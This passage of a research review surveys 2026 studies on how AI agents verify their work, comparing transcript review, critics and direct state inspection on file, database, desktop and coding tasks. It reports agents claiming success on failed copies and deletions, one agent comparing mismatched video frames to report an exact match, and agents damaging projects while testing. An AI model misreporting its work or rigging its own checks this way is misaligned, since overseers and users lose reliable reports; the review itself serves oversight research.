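Inspection helped both models, especially the small one. Without it, performance fell most on meeting requirements, even though the main argument for the tool is that it reveals visual faults. A second version of the tool checks the draft text and reports the number of slides and the language. These simple checks may account for much of the difference, and may have contributed more than the pictures did.

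Zheng and colleagues also suspected that an agent is too lenient when it judges a slide it has just made, so they added a critic while producing example runs to train the small model. After the agent inspected a slide, a separate instance of Gemini 3 Pro received the image and the slide's files, but not the agent's account of its work. The system inserted the critique from this instance into the agent's transcript as though it were the agent's next thought. The agent then revised the slide.

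On the same 300 runs, the critic flagged 308 layout faults, compared with the agent's 212, and 101 rendering faults, such as blank slides, compared with the agent's 43. Some of the additional flags could be false alarms. A small model trained on 300 runs with the critic improved by 0.20 points, compared with 0.12 for one trained on 300 runs without it. This fits the earlier finding by Khullar and colleagues that models rate their own code more accurately in a new conversation. However, the finished system has no critic, partly because agents don't always make the changes that a critic recommends. The experiment shows that a critic can improve training examples, but does not establish how much one would help during ordinary use.

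### A verdict without a diagnosis

Reflexion relies on the model to work out why it failed. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined how well this worked in published logs of GPT-3.5 playing ALFWorld. The agent needed at least one reflection in 50 of the 134 tasks. In 16 of these, at least half of the reflections after the first were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections from those 16 tasks named the task's object. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

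The game repeated the correct instructions at the start of every attempt, so the agent had the information it needed to see that its reflections were wrong. Dixit and colleagues attribute these errors to the pass-or-fail verdict, which doesn't show which step went wrong. The model made up a plausible explanation, stored it and acted on it in the next attempt.

To fix this, they wrote a small program that searched the transcript for repeated actions and actions that had produced the response "Nothing happens", then added these to the prompt for the next reflection. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%. The program made no new observations, so this improvement came from better use of the existing transcript. The new prompt also restated the task and included an instruction to name exact objects, which may explain much of the rise.

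Better reflections rarely led to success. The agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, compared with 2 when it had no memory of earlier attempts. Without the remedy, GPT-4o mini, a newer model, named the right object in every reflection, but it also solved only 2 tasks. These figures should be treated with some caution, because the paper gives an average of 7.6 attempts to solve the 16 tasks in the original logs, but also counts none of them as solved within ten attempts. This inconsistency doesn't affect the finding about what the reflections contained.

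More detailed feedback doesn't guarantee a correct judgement either. *Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026) had agents judge their own answers after they had received execution results, error messages or other tool output. In multi-turn tasks, the agents flagged correct answers as wrong at rates above 44%. Ordinary reinforcement learning made them better at solving tasks but barely improved these judgements. An agent that redid every answer it judged wrong would often replace correct ones.

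### An instruction to reflect on top of execution feedback

Modern agents already receive tool results as they work. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) tested what a separate instruction to reflect adds to this, using 110 fluid-flow problems. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, had to set up each problem for OpenFOAM, a simulation program, and run it. An attempt succeeded only if the computed flow was close enough to a reference solution.

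The agent solved 106 problems, or 96.4%. With an added instruction to reflect on its files before starting the simulation, it again solved 106.

Being able to run commands and respond to the results mattered far more. Shi and Zhang counted 79 problems solved within two OpenFOAM commands, 85 within three, 99 within five and 106 within ten. They attribute the increase to repairs guided by error messages and logs, though some of it probably occurred because certain problems need more than two commands even if nothing goes wrong. Tutorials also helped, since the agent solved only 89 problems without them.

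The result supports only a narrow conclusion about reflection. The original prompt already told the agent to work through a checklist and compare its files for consistency before running anything, so the experiment tested the effect of adding one more instruction of the same kind. Only four failures remained for the added instruction to prevent, and Shi and Zhang ran each version once. The added reflection also came before the simulation, when the agent had no results to reflect on. An instruction to examine the results afterwards might have had a different effect.

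Such an examination could help, because a simulation can run to the end and still be wrong. In some tests on these problems, a score based on whether the simulation ran properly differed by about 20 percentage points from one based on the computed flow. An agent that treats the absence of an error message as success would miss simulations that finish with wrong results.

### The mirror loop

If a model repeatedly revises the same text without new information, its changes tend to get smaller. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that such a model is only rephrasing itself, and that a single outside check can break the pattern.

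The experiment used three small models from 2024: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They produced 144 sequences of ten revisions each, on arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective writing. In half of the sequences, the model received one outside check at the third step, such as a calculation or a verified fact, and in the other half it received none.

DeVilling measured how much the text changed at each step by normalised edit distance, roughly the share of characters one would have to change to turn one version into the next. In the sequences without a check, this distance fell from 0.193 in the early steps to 0.087 in the later ones. In the sequences with a check, it rose from 0.148 just before the check to 0.190 just after, an increase of 28%.

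That increase doesn't show that the answers got better. Edit distance is high when a model replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and zero when it leaves a correct answer alone. Adding almost any new text to a prompt is likely to change the next output, so the experiment needed a comparison in which the model received an irrelevant fact at the third step, but DeVilling describes none. DeVilling reports that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly without a check, but gives no accuracy figures for the sequences that had one.

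The data also only loosely fit the idea of a universal loop. By the paper's main criterion, only 9 of GPT-4o mini's 24 sequences without a check reached a plateau. The theoretical claim that a model can't make progress without new evidence is also too strong, because models in the satisfiability experiments described earlier fixed many wrong answers with only the original formula to consult.

DeVilling invites readers to suggest a better measure in *Why LLMs can’t self-correct without grounding*, a summary for a general audience. A much more direct measure would be the share of wrong answers the model fixes and the share of right answers it breaks, both with a useful check and with an irrelevant one. The current experiment shows that new input makes a model change its text again, which is weak evidence about whether it finds its errors.

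### Task success and side effects

Most of these methods ask whether the agent achieved its goal. Collateral damage concerns everything else. Let *s*₀ be the environment state before the agent starts, *s*₁ the state afterwards, and *A* the set of records that the user authorised it to change. In the running example, the task has succeeded if

no inactive customer remains in *s*₁.

If nobody else changes the database in the meantime, the agent has done no collateral damage if

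*s*₁(*r*) = *s*₀(*r*) for every record *r* outside *A*.

Only the second condition requires a baseline. Even a perfectly accurate report that the first condition holds gives the agent no information about the second.

The experiments above seldom had to deal with this. An answer to a quiz question has no side effects, and ALFWorld starts afresh before each attempt. Suppose an agent used each method after deleting the twelve customers, when the database had also silently deleted forty invoices:

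- With Reflexion, the evaluator would check whether the inactive customers were gone. They are, so it would report success, and the agent would never write a reflection. The rule used in ALFWorld wouldn't trigger one either, because a single successful deletion involves no repeated actions.
- With CRITIC, the agent would query the database to test its claim that it had deleted the inactive customers. The query would confirm the claim. The agent could discover the loss only if it also thought to ask about linked records, and it would still need a baseline or the table definitions to interpret the answer.
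- DeepPresenter's inspection tool shows the whole slide and not only the part that the agent edited. An agent that enlarges a heading can therefore see that it has pushed a chart off the page. A similar view of the customers table would not include the invoices, so the tool would have to show linked tables as well.
- The simulation agent responds to errors and logs, but a successful cascade produces no error.

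Error messages can lead an agent to do damage. If the database had blocked the deletion of customers with invoices, an agent might have deleted the invoices first so that its next attempt would succeed. A reviewer could at least find that deletion by rereading the transcript.

All of these methods could look for side effects if their designers changed what the methods check. Reflexion's evaluator, for example, could compare every table with a backup. If it then returned only "fail", that would show that something was wrong, but the agent might misdiagnose it, as the agent with the mug did. A list of the forty missing invoices would be more useful. The agent would also have to restore them, because a company's database, unlike ALFWorld, doesn't reset before the next attempt.

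## Comparisons of transcript review with state inspection

An agent that receives fresh information and tries again may score higher because it found an error, or only because it had another attempt. To separate the two, researchers can have several reviewers judge the same finished runs, each with different evidence. In most such studies, the reviewer is a separate model or program, not the agent that did the work.

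### Checking a copied file

Orzechowski and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They ran agents on Onedata, a live service that stores files at several independently operated sites. In one task, the agent had to copy a file to a particular site and confirm that it had arrived. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama 3.3 70B, each attempted this eight times, with tools for starting the copy and for reading the service's state.

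A program outside the agent's session checked the target site every three seconds. A copy succeeded if at least one of these checks found the right number of bytes there within 30 seconds. By this standard, 33 of the 56 copies succeeded and 23 failed. The researchers then judged the same runs in four simpler ways:

- The agent's own report counts as approval if the agent says it has finished.
- Monitoring of calls and service health approves a run unless a call fails or the service raises an alarm.
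- A transcript judge, Claude Sonnet 5, reads the agent's actions and final answer but can't query the service.
- A single state read checks the service once, when the agent reports.

The table also includes a second task, in which the agents had to delete a file from every site.

| Way of judging | Failed copies approved (of 23) | Successful copies not approved (of 33) | Failed deletions approved (of 16) |
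|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| Calls and service health | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| Transcript judge | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Single state read | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The program that kept checking until the deadline would have no errors in this table, but only because its verdict defines success.

The agents' own reports were misleading evidence about the copies. Agents claimed to have finished in 91% of the failed runs and 73% of the successful ones, so a run was slightly more likely to have failed if the agent claimed to have finished.

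The transcript judge approved 13 of the 33 successful copies and none of the failed ones, which is better than chance. It withheld approval from the other 20 successful copies (61%). In four of those cases, the researchers' software couldn't interpret the output. In the other 16, the judge was probably too strict or lacked proof that the file had arrived.

The transcripts contained evidence of many failures. In 19 of the 23 failed runs, the agent had never started a valid copy or had named the wrong target. Some models gave a site's ordinary name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the call, but nothing arrived. A reviewer who knew which identifier the service required could find that mistake by rereading the transcript.

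The single state read did almost perfectly on copies, partly because the agents reported late enough for the files to arrive first. None of the files had arrived within ten seconds, so a read in that time would have rejected all 33 successful copies. Only 15 had arrived within twenty seconds.

In a further 56 runs, Orzechowski and colleagues delayed the transfer by 35 seconds, so that every copy missed the deadline even though the calls succeeded. Agents claimed success in 37 of these runs, the transcript judge approved one, and the single state read approved none. Because no run succeeded, a judge that rejected everything would have got a perfect score.

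### What the agents had read before claiming success

The agent had made at least one check before 20 of the 21 false reports in the first test, so most of them were not due to a failure to check.

| What the agent's check showed | False reports |
|---|---|
| Nothing at the target site | 6 |
| The transfer job had started, although no data had arrived | 5 |
| The file had arrived, but after the deadline | 5 |
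| The parent folder contained data, which the agent mistook for the file | 4 |
| No check | 1 |

In six runs, the transcript directly contradicted the agent's report, and rereading it could have been enough to catch the contradiction. In nine others, the agent had checked the job or the folder instead of the file. A careful reviewer could notice this from the transcript, but would need a new query to find out whether the file was there.

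The late arrivals are a harsher test than they seem, because the agents' instructions didn't mention the 30-second deadline. An agent that found the file after 35 seconds reported the current state correctly. The paper counts five of these cases in this breakdown but four elsewhere.

### Checking a deletion

A deletion succeeded if the file had disappeared from its folder and no site still held any of its data. Of 56 deletions, 40 met this condition in time. The transcript judge approved none of the 56, calling 44 undetermined and 12 failed. Because it approved nothing, the fact that it approved no failed deletions does not show whether it can recognise one.

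The single state read approved nine of the 16 failed deletions. Orzechowski and colleagues don't explain why it did so much worse here than on copies, but their definitions leave three possibilities. Any scheduled check that found the full condition met before the deadline would have made the run a success, so a read that approved a failed run must have come after the deadline, fallen between two scheduled checks, or covered less than the full condition. If it covered less, the agent may have been misled in the same way, since a file can vanish from its folder while a site still stores its contents. Every false report of a deletion followed a read that the agent made after deleting the file.

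The researchers also tried letting the outside program decide when an agent could finish. If the required state had not appeared, the program either waited longer or sent the agent back with the correct target. Half of the 112 copies had the added delay. The program eventually approved 109 of the 112, and later checks contradicted none of these approvals. This procedure raised model costs by 5% to 17% for the two Claude models.

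In a separate test, giving agents the exact target, success condition and deadline also helped, reducing failed copies from 23 to 8 out of 56. But the agents still claimed success in six of the eight failures, so clearer instructions improved their actions much more than their reports.

These comparisons concern whether the agent completed the task. The outside program checked only the state named in its success condition, and Orzechowski and colleagues point out that it can enforce a limit on side effects only if the condition includes one. Without such a limit, an agent that copied the right file but overwrote another would still pass.

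### The same judge with and without tools

The file-copying study used a model to read transcripts and a fixed program to check the state, so the reviewers differed in more than their access to the state. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had the same judge model assess the same runs with and without access to tools. The 516 runs covered 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office documents. The judges had not done the tasks themselves and only decided whether each run, or each item in a research answer, was correct.

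For web research, the judge could search for evidence. For the other tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment so the judge could inspect the state the agent had left.

They scored the judges by F1, which here combines precision, the share of approved runs that really succeeded, with recall, the share of successful runs that the judge approved:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

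The table gives F1 as a percentage. The main comparison includes only two models with tools, but Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest judge without tools, is a useful reference.

| Task | GPT-5 mini, without → with tools | DeepSeek V3.2, without → with tools | Gemini 3 Pro, without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web research | 60.8 → 65.9 | 63.7 → 72.5 | 72.7 |
| In-depth web research | 68.4 → 75.7 | 62.9 → 82.1 | 81.3 |
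| Files | 60.4 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 72.6 | 75.7 |
| Databases | 65.5 → 67.3 | 66.3 → 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Presentations | 45.1 → 76.3 | 58.4 → 83.1 | 76.1 |
| Text documents | 48.4 → 72.2 | 69.8 → 78.6 | 72.1 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 → 81.9 | 70.1 → 79.7 | 74.3 |
| Average | 59.0 → 72.4 | 64.5 → 77.3 | 75.1 |

Tools raised the average by about 13 points for both models. Much of that gain came from office documents, which make up three of the seven categories but only a fifth of the runs. For files and databases, which are closer to the deleted-customers example, the gains ranged from 2 to 12 points. They were probably smaller because file and database tools return text describing what they did, whereas much of the record of an office task consists of clicks and keystrokes.

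An F1 of 65% is also no better than a judge would get by approving every run, if half of the runs succeeded. That judge would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 67%. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of successful and failed database runs, and even with tools for accessing the database, GPT-5 mini scored 67.3% on these, about the same as approving every run.

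Gemini 3 Pro without tools did slightly better than DeepSeek with tools on broad web research, files and databases, but 5 to 7 points worse on office documents. Its average was also higher than that of GPT-5 mini with tools, although Shi and colleagues write that judges with tools consistently beat the best judges without them. When the transcript contains most of the evidence, a judge that reads it better can apparently make up for having no access to the environment.

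More reasoning did not reliably substitute for inspecting the state. GPT-5 mini with tools averaged 72.4% at its low reasoning setting, 76.0% at medium and 73.8% at high. Allowing DeepSeek more rounds of tool use raised its scores in the categories the researchers tested, especially when the initial limit was small.

### Judging work on a screen

In office tasks, a record of the screen can mislead. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people judge 120 runs by agents that operated ordinary desktop programs, then compared those verdicts with the verdicts of two automated methods. One method used a model judge, which read the agent's reasoning and actions and selected screenshots to examine. The other used a set of programs that read the applications' state directly, for example from saved files or settings databases. For any given task, both methods used the same checklist.

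The programs agreed with the human verdict on 113 runs, and the model judge agreed with it on 95. Small visual differences caused some of the judge's mistakes. An agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells, or change a setting inside a partly hidden panel. In a terminal window, the important output may have scrolled out of view.

The programs needed a lot of debugging. An earlier version agreed with people in 85% of cases, compared with 79% for the model judge, and the final version agreed in 94%. To find faults, the researchers ran the programs on 450 other tasks and compared the results with a language model's verdicts. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was at fault in 76 of these. A reviewer that reads the transcript can therefore help find faults in a state check, even if it is less accurate overall.

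The choice of tasks also favoured the programs, because Wei and colleagues kept only those whose success a program could check. They left out 17 tasks whose outcome depended partly on appearance, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connected the right boxes. For those tasks, a screenshot may be better evidence than the saved file.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines transcript review with state inspection. Its reviewing agent starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the actions. If these aren't enough to judge the result, it opens earlier screenshots. If those aren't enough either, it runs commands or operates the computer to inspect the state. The agent never reviews its own session, although in one set of tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the tasks and separately reviewed them.

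On 361 desktop tasks, removing the tools for inspecting the environment lowered this reviewer's accuracy from 83.1% to 78.5% on the Claude runs and from 85.0% to 79.2% on runs by UI-TARS 1.5 7B, a much weaker agent. Removing access to earlier screenshots while keeping the other tools lowered accuracy to 80.5% and 82.2%, respectively. Fresh inspection and the record of the run each contributed something the other didn't. However, the full reviewer averaged 17.4 steps on the Claude runs, compared with 6.4 without the environment tools.

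Those figures use the benchmark's own scripts as the standard. The scripts sometimes reject valid solutions, which can happen when a script's author had only one acceptable result in mind, so a reviewer that disagrees with a script isn't always wrong. With human judgments of the Claude runs as the standard, the reviewer's accuracy was 92.9%. A model judge that read all the actions and the last 15 screenshots reached 84.7%.

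### Signals that model judges missed

Gemini's results without tools leave open how much more a reviewer could learn from transcripts. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested this on 9,876 runs in tau2-bench, in which agents serve customers of simulated airlines, shops and phone companies. A program compared each run's final state with the required one and found 1,730 failures. The agent had claimed success in 616 of them, about a third.

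Five models tried to distinguish a sample of these false successes from real ones, and none was reviewing its own session. The highest AUROC across five prompts was 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that score after Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.58, or 0.63 if it also received the benchmark's description of the task and the expected actions.

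The agent's closing message probably misled the judges. When Advani compared runs that had failed to complete the task, the judges tended to rate those in which the agent admitted failure as less complete than those in which it claimed success.

Simple text classifiers did much better. These programs count words and pairs of words, then learn from labelled examples which ones tend to accompany false success. They scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on tasks outside their training data. Useful signals included "successfully", "has been" and "refund of".

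A classifier of this kind learns that runs with certain wording often fail, which gives a better estimate of the probability of failure for that type of transcript. It doesn't determine whether a particular refund exists. It still reviews only the transcript, so the limit for identical transcripts applies to it.

The labels are also a problem. Advani counted a failed run as a false success if its closing message contained a phrase such as "successfully" and no admission of failure. Successful runs didn't have to contain any such phrase, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising the phrases used to define false successes. Training on everything except the closing message lowered the AUROC only from 0.934 to 0.924, which suggests that the classifier didn't rely heavily on those phrases. But scores above 0.9 on this benchmark occurred only when training and test runs shared tasks,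 so the classifier may have learned which tasks agents tend to fail.

The signals transferred poorly to new settings. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on shops, or the reverse, scored between 0.66 and 0.70, only slightly above the best model judge. With 100 examples of each class from the new setting, the simplest classifier recovered to 0.83. Someone has to compare the agent's claims with the environment state to label those examples, so the method reduces the need for inspection but doesn't eliminate it.

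Advani reports an even larger gap on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, where the best judge had an AUROC of 0.54 and a classifier 0.95. This result is much weaker evidence against the judges. Every run in the test had failed, and the AUROC measured whether a reviewer could separate agents that claimed success from those that admitted failure. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed the task, so a perfect judge would have answered no every time, with full confidence, and scored 0.5.

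The paper's practical comparison has a similar flaw. According to Advani, a company that could check only a tenth of its runs would find 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. But the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and almost half of the judge's. When almost half the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs would find only about a fifth of the false successes. The AUROC scores on tau2-bench don't have this problem, because they don't depend on how common false success is.

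### Agents reviewing their own work

Judges that assess a run after it ends can't establish how well an agent reviews its own work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this most directly, comparing 17 ways of organising reviews across seven coding models. It used two sets of tasks: varied command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and real software problems from SWE-bench Verified. Without any added review, the agents solved an average of 55% of the selected Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the selected SWE-bench Verified tasks.

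In one group of tests, when the agent first tried to finish, the harness sent it a single message and then accepted its next attempt to stop. One message told the agent to reread all its changes and look for mistakes. Another told it to run what it had changed and read the output. A third stated that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although no check had been run.

In another group, a separate critic model, Qwen3.7-Plus, reviewed the work. It is cheaper to run than most of the coding models. The critic started in a new conversation and could run its own tests in the live environment, but it was instructed not to change the work. If it objected, the agent received its findings and could revise.

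| Review | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Gain on SWE-bench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent rereads its changes | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Agent runs what it changed | 2.6 to 4.8 | −0.5 to 4.1 |
| Agent is told that its work failed a check | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 |
| Critic with the task and the changes | 5.9 to 6.9 | 5.1 to 6.6 |
| Critic with the transcript as well | 8.4 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.1 |

The ranges cover variants of each method that differed in details such as when the message arrived and whether it appeared to come from the user or the system.

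Rereading had almost no effect on average. The gains of 0.7 and 0.5 points amount to three or four extra solved tasks in roughly 600 runs per method on each benchmark. But the effect varied widely between models, ranging from a loss of 8.3 points to a gain of 10.7 on Terminal-Bench.

The agents kept their tools and could reopen files, so this was not a pure test of transcript-only review. They typically took four to six more steps after the request to reread. Their access to the files makes the result more striking, because they still gained little when the harness prompted them only to reread.

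The invented rejection worked better, although it gave the agent no information about its work. On Terminal-Bench, agents typically took 12 to 19 more steps after receiving it as a user message. In one case, the agent had to write a pattern that finds dates in lines containing an internet address. After the false rejection, it ran more tests, found that its pattern missed dates placed before the address, and fixed it. The extra steps raised total costs to between 1.48 and 1.76 times the baseline. Lying to the agent is also an odd way to review its work, and it might stop working if models learned to expect it.

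Critics gave larger or similar gains for much less money. Costs, including the agent's revisions, were 1.13 to 1.25 times the baseline on Terminal-Bench and at most 1.04 times on SWE-bench. On the same date-finding task, an unreviewed agent passed all 39 of its own final tests and still failed. In another run, a critic tried a case that the agent's tests left out, a line with the date before the address, and reported that the pattern found nothing. The agent then repaired the pattern.

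The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using a separate critic, because the critic was also a different model from the agent, had much longer instructions and returned specific findings. Still, the advantage fits the earlier result that models rate their own code more accurately in a new conversation.

### What the transcript adds for a reviewer that can look

Both kinds of critic could inspect the live environment, so the last two rows of the table show the effect of adding the transcript. On Terminal-Bench, it raised the gain by about 2.5 points. On SWE-bench, it raised the gain by one point under one set of instructions and lowered it by 2.7 points under another. Including the transcript also raised the critic's own cost by 29% to 43%.

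Zhang and colleagues ran a third test with 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game. People compared the reviewed and unreviewed versions without knowing which was which. The net preference (the share who preferred the reviewed version minus the share who preferred the unreviewed one) averaged 21 points for critics with only the changes and 13 for critics that also had the transcript. Most of the gain came from Qwen3.8-Max, whose results improved by more than 70 points with either critic. Without that model, the averages were about 11 and 4. When the critics had to look at the finished product on screen, the difference between them nearly disappeared, with overall net preferences of 24 and 22.

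The researchers recommend giving the critic the task and the changes by default. This is sensible for these benchmarks, which mainly test whether the result works. A reviewer looking for collateral damage may need the transcript more, because its commands show where else to look. A list of changed program files would not include an email the agent sent or a database record it deleted.

### When checking does the damage

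Two of the published cases involve agents that spoiled their work while testing it. The task was to set up a server that publishes two versions of a project as web pages. In one run, the harness prompted Kimi K2.7 Code to check its work by using it. The agent added test text to both published versions, left it there and failed the task. In the other, Qwen3.7-Max was told at the start to test its work. It deleted the whole project to prepare for another test, which also removed the script that published the pages. It rebuilt both, but the result failed. The same models passed in the runs without these instructions.

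In these small examples, a check caused collateral damage. An agent working on the customer database could do the same by adding an invented customer to test its deletion command and forgetting to remove it. A query that only reads the invoices doesn't carry this risk. Each agent's harmful commands were in its transcript, so a reviewer could have found them by rereading it.

### The missing experiment

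All six studies measured whether the agent completed its task, but none separately measured changes it made outside the task. SWE-bench comes closest because it also reruns tests that passed before the agent edited the code, which catches some accidental breakage, but Zhang and colleagues don't report those failures separately. No published experiment seems to have varied reviewers' access to the environment and measured how much unintended damage they find.

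Such an experiment could use pairs of runs like the deletion of twelve customers, where both runs have the same transcript but only one database has lost forty invoices. One group of reviewers would receive only the transcript, a second could also query the current database, and a third would have both of these and a baseline. The first group couldn't tell the two runs apart, because the transcripts are identical.

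The result for reviewers that can query the database is much harder to predict, because it depends on whether they check the invoices without being prompted. In the existing studies, reviewers could learn from the task description what to look for, such as a file at a certain site or a value in a certain cell, but the instruction to delete inactive customers doesn't mention invoices.

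## How well agents check the environment themselves

In most of the comparisons above, the experimenters told the reviewer what to judge and gave it a way to check. A working agent has to decide for itself whether and where to look, and when it has seen enough. Agents usually check something. In the file-copying tests, for example, they made at least one check before 20 of their 21 false reports. Several experiments from 2026 measured how much agents find through such checks.

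### Checking a finished solution

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, three times each. The agents could run any command, and the harness's standard prompt did not tell them to test their work.

An agent may repair its work after a check, so its final score doesn't show whether the check gave the right verdict. Luo and colleagues therefore reconstructed the work as it stood before the agent checked it:

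1. Three language models read the record of each run and voted on the exact tool call after which the agent first had a complete solution. The solution could be wrong, but a plan or an unfinished draft did not count.
2. A program started a fresh copy of the environment and repeated the agent's commands up to and including that call.
3. The benchmark's official tests scored the result. The agent never saw this score.

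The three models also labelled whether the agent's first round of checks exposed an error, exposed none, or gave no usable result.

In one run, the agent had to complete a machine-checkable proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. Its first complete proof was wrong, as the replay confirmed. The agent ran the proof checker, which rejected one line. It rewrote that part and ran the checker again, and the proof passed. This run counts as an error detected and repaired.

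The table shows the average of the ten models, along with the weakest model and one of the two strongest.

| Measure | Average | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complete solutions that were correct | 31.93% | 12.02% | 49.24% |
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.53% | 99.59% | 100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the checks exposed an error | 61.43% | 69.75% | 49.60% |
| Solutions passing the agent's checks that were correct | 51.52% | 29.75% | 64.21% |
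| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% | 23.65% | 75.46% |
| Final solutions that were correct | 57.34% | 26.60% | 78.65% |

The agents almost always checked, but even listing a folder to confirm that a file existed counted as a check. The detection rate can also overstate how many errors the agents noticed, because an error counted as detected if it was visible in the check's output, even if the agent overlooked it.

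In another respect, the detection rate understates how many errors agents find, because it covers only the first round of checks. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose by 29 points after its first complete solutions, so it must have corrected more than half of the wrong ones. Errors that it exposed in the first round and then repaired account for only about 37% of the wrong solutions (0.50 × 0.75), so it must have found many of the others later.

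Passing a check was real but weak evidence that a solution was right. On average, 90.25% of correct solutions passed, and so did nearly 39% of wrong ones. Since 32% of the solutions were correct to begin with, the probability that a passing solution was correct was roughly

0.32 × 0.90 / (0.32 × 0.90 + 0.68 × 0.39) ≈ 0.52.

The check therefore raised the probability from about 32% to 52%. This result depends heavily on the starting figure. If only 1% of an agent's runs cause collateral damage, 99% of the runs that pass a worthless check will be harmless.

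GPT-5.5 exposed a smaller share of its errors than Qwen3.5 9B did. This is probably because a weak model makes more obvious mistakes, such as programs that don't run, while a strong model's remaining errors are harder to find. GPT-5.5 was much better at repairing the errors it did find.

The three models' labels matched human-checked labels only 77% to 87% of the time on a sample of 20 runs. Luo and colleagues also trained three smaller models on examples in which a stronger model took over after the smaller model's first complete solution, then checked and repaired it. This training raised the smaller models' success rates by 10 to 17 percentage points.

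### Tests that share the agent's assumptions

*FeatureArc* (2026) reports a similar figure for coding agents that add features to a program in stages. When an agent's own final tests passed, the new feature passed hidden tests in only 52.7% of stages. That share was 24.5% if the agent had failed the previous stage.

To account for differences in task difficulty, *FeatureArc* also compared runs at the same stage of the same task, where some agents ended with their own tests passing and others with them failing. Of the work that ended with passing tests, 52.9% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% of the work that ended with failing ones. The agents' own tests therefore barely distinguished correct work from incorrect work. When one of these tests failed, the agents usually dismissed it.

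One reason is that an agent may misread a requirement, then write a program that does the wrong thing and a test that checks for the same wrong behaviour. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) adds that even an agent that has understood its instructions tests only the behaviour it thought of.

*VerifierBench* (2026) found a clear case of this among agents that write programs to judge other agents' solutions. Some of these programs contained a rule that the task did not justify, such as rejecting any solution that edits a certain kind of file. In eight of 16 such programs, the agent had tested its rule only on solutions that the rule allowed, so more tests of the same sort would all have passed.

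A check can also be too general. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined failed programs for finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures deform. The most common faults in the agents' own checks were testing a narrow range of cases and relying on general properties that a wrong calculation can also have. One agent's program passed all of the agent's own tests but failed all six of the benchmark's checks.

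An agent's final report may not reveal how well it checked its work. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, read the records of 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3 had failed in a harness called openJiuwen. In 35 of them, the agent finished with a report, and each time it claimed to have verified every requirement. In three of these runs, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed it on something other than its own work, and the same items failed the official tests.

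In one task, an agent had to design the electronics of a simple game console so that the video output exactly matched a reference picture, which the agent did not have. The agent wrote its own model of the console and compared the design's output with the model's. Genuine repairs removed most of the differences, but the agent eliminated the rest by comparing frame 60 from its model with frame 40 from the design.

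The harness then prompted the agent to check every requirement again. The agent spent seven more turns doing so with the same faulty comparison and reported that the picture was exact, but 123 of 61,440 pixels were wrong. In a different harness, the same model repaired the remaining defect and passed.

These 35 reports don't show how reliable a claim of full verification is in general, because Li and colleagues selected failed runs and don't say how often agents made the claim in successful ones. If agents make it after every task, it doesn't help distinguish success from failure. The console case shows why reminding an agent to check again may achieve little if it repeats the same check.

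Compulsory checks can still work well. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that design 3D parts with engineering software. Without verification, the agents claimed to have finished in 153 of 156 attempts. In 22 attempts, they claimed success for a valid shape that failed at least one requirement. Enforcing verification removed nearly all of these false claims and raised the success rate from 64.1% to 77.6%. Reliable checks may be easier to write for a part than for a large program.

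### Failures that were already in view

An agent can make a false claim because it didn't look, or because it looked and drew the wrong conclusion. The two causes are often hard to tell apart in text records, but a study of robots distinguished them by reusing the agents' own camera images.

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, control simulated robot arms. The 30 tasks included building a chain of dominoes and moving a chess piece. The agents had to decide when they had finished, and a program judged success from the objects' recorded positions.

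| Measure | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts that ended in a claim of completion | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False claims made without a new observation | 69.7% | 92.1% |
| False claims that a fresh judge rejected | 70.2% | 80.9% |

The fresh judge was GPT-6 Astra in a new conversation. It received the task and the last images the agent received before making its claim, but nothing new.

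Bai and colleagues limited the last two measures to 23 tasks. They left out six tasks whose outcomes are hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune, and one that neither agent completed. On the remaining tasks, the judge accepted at least 95% of each agent's true claims.

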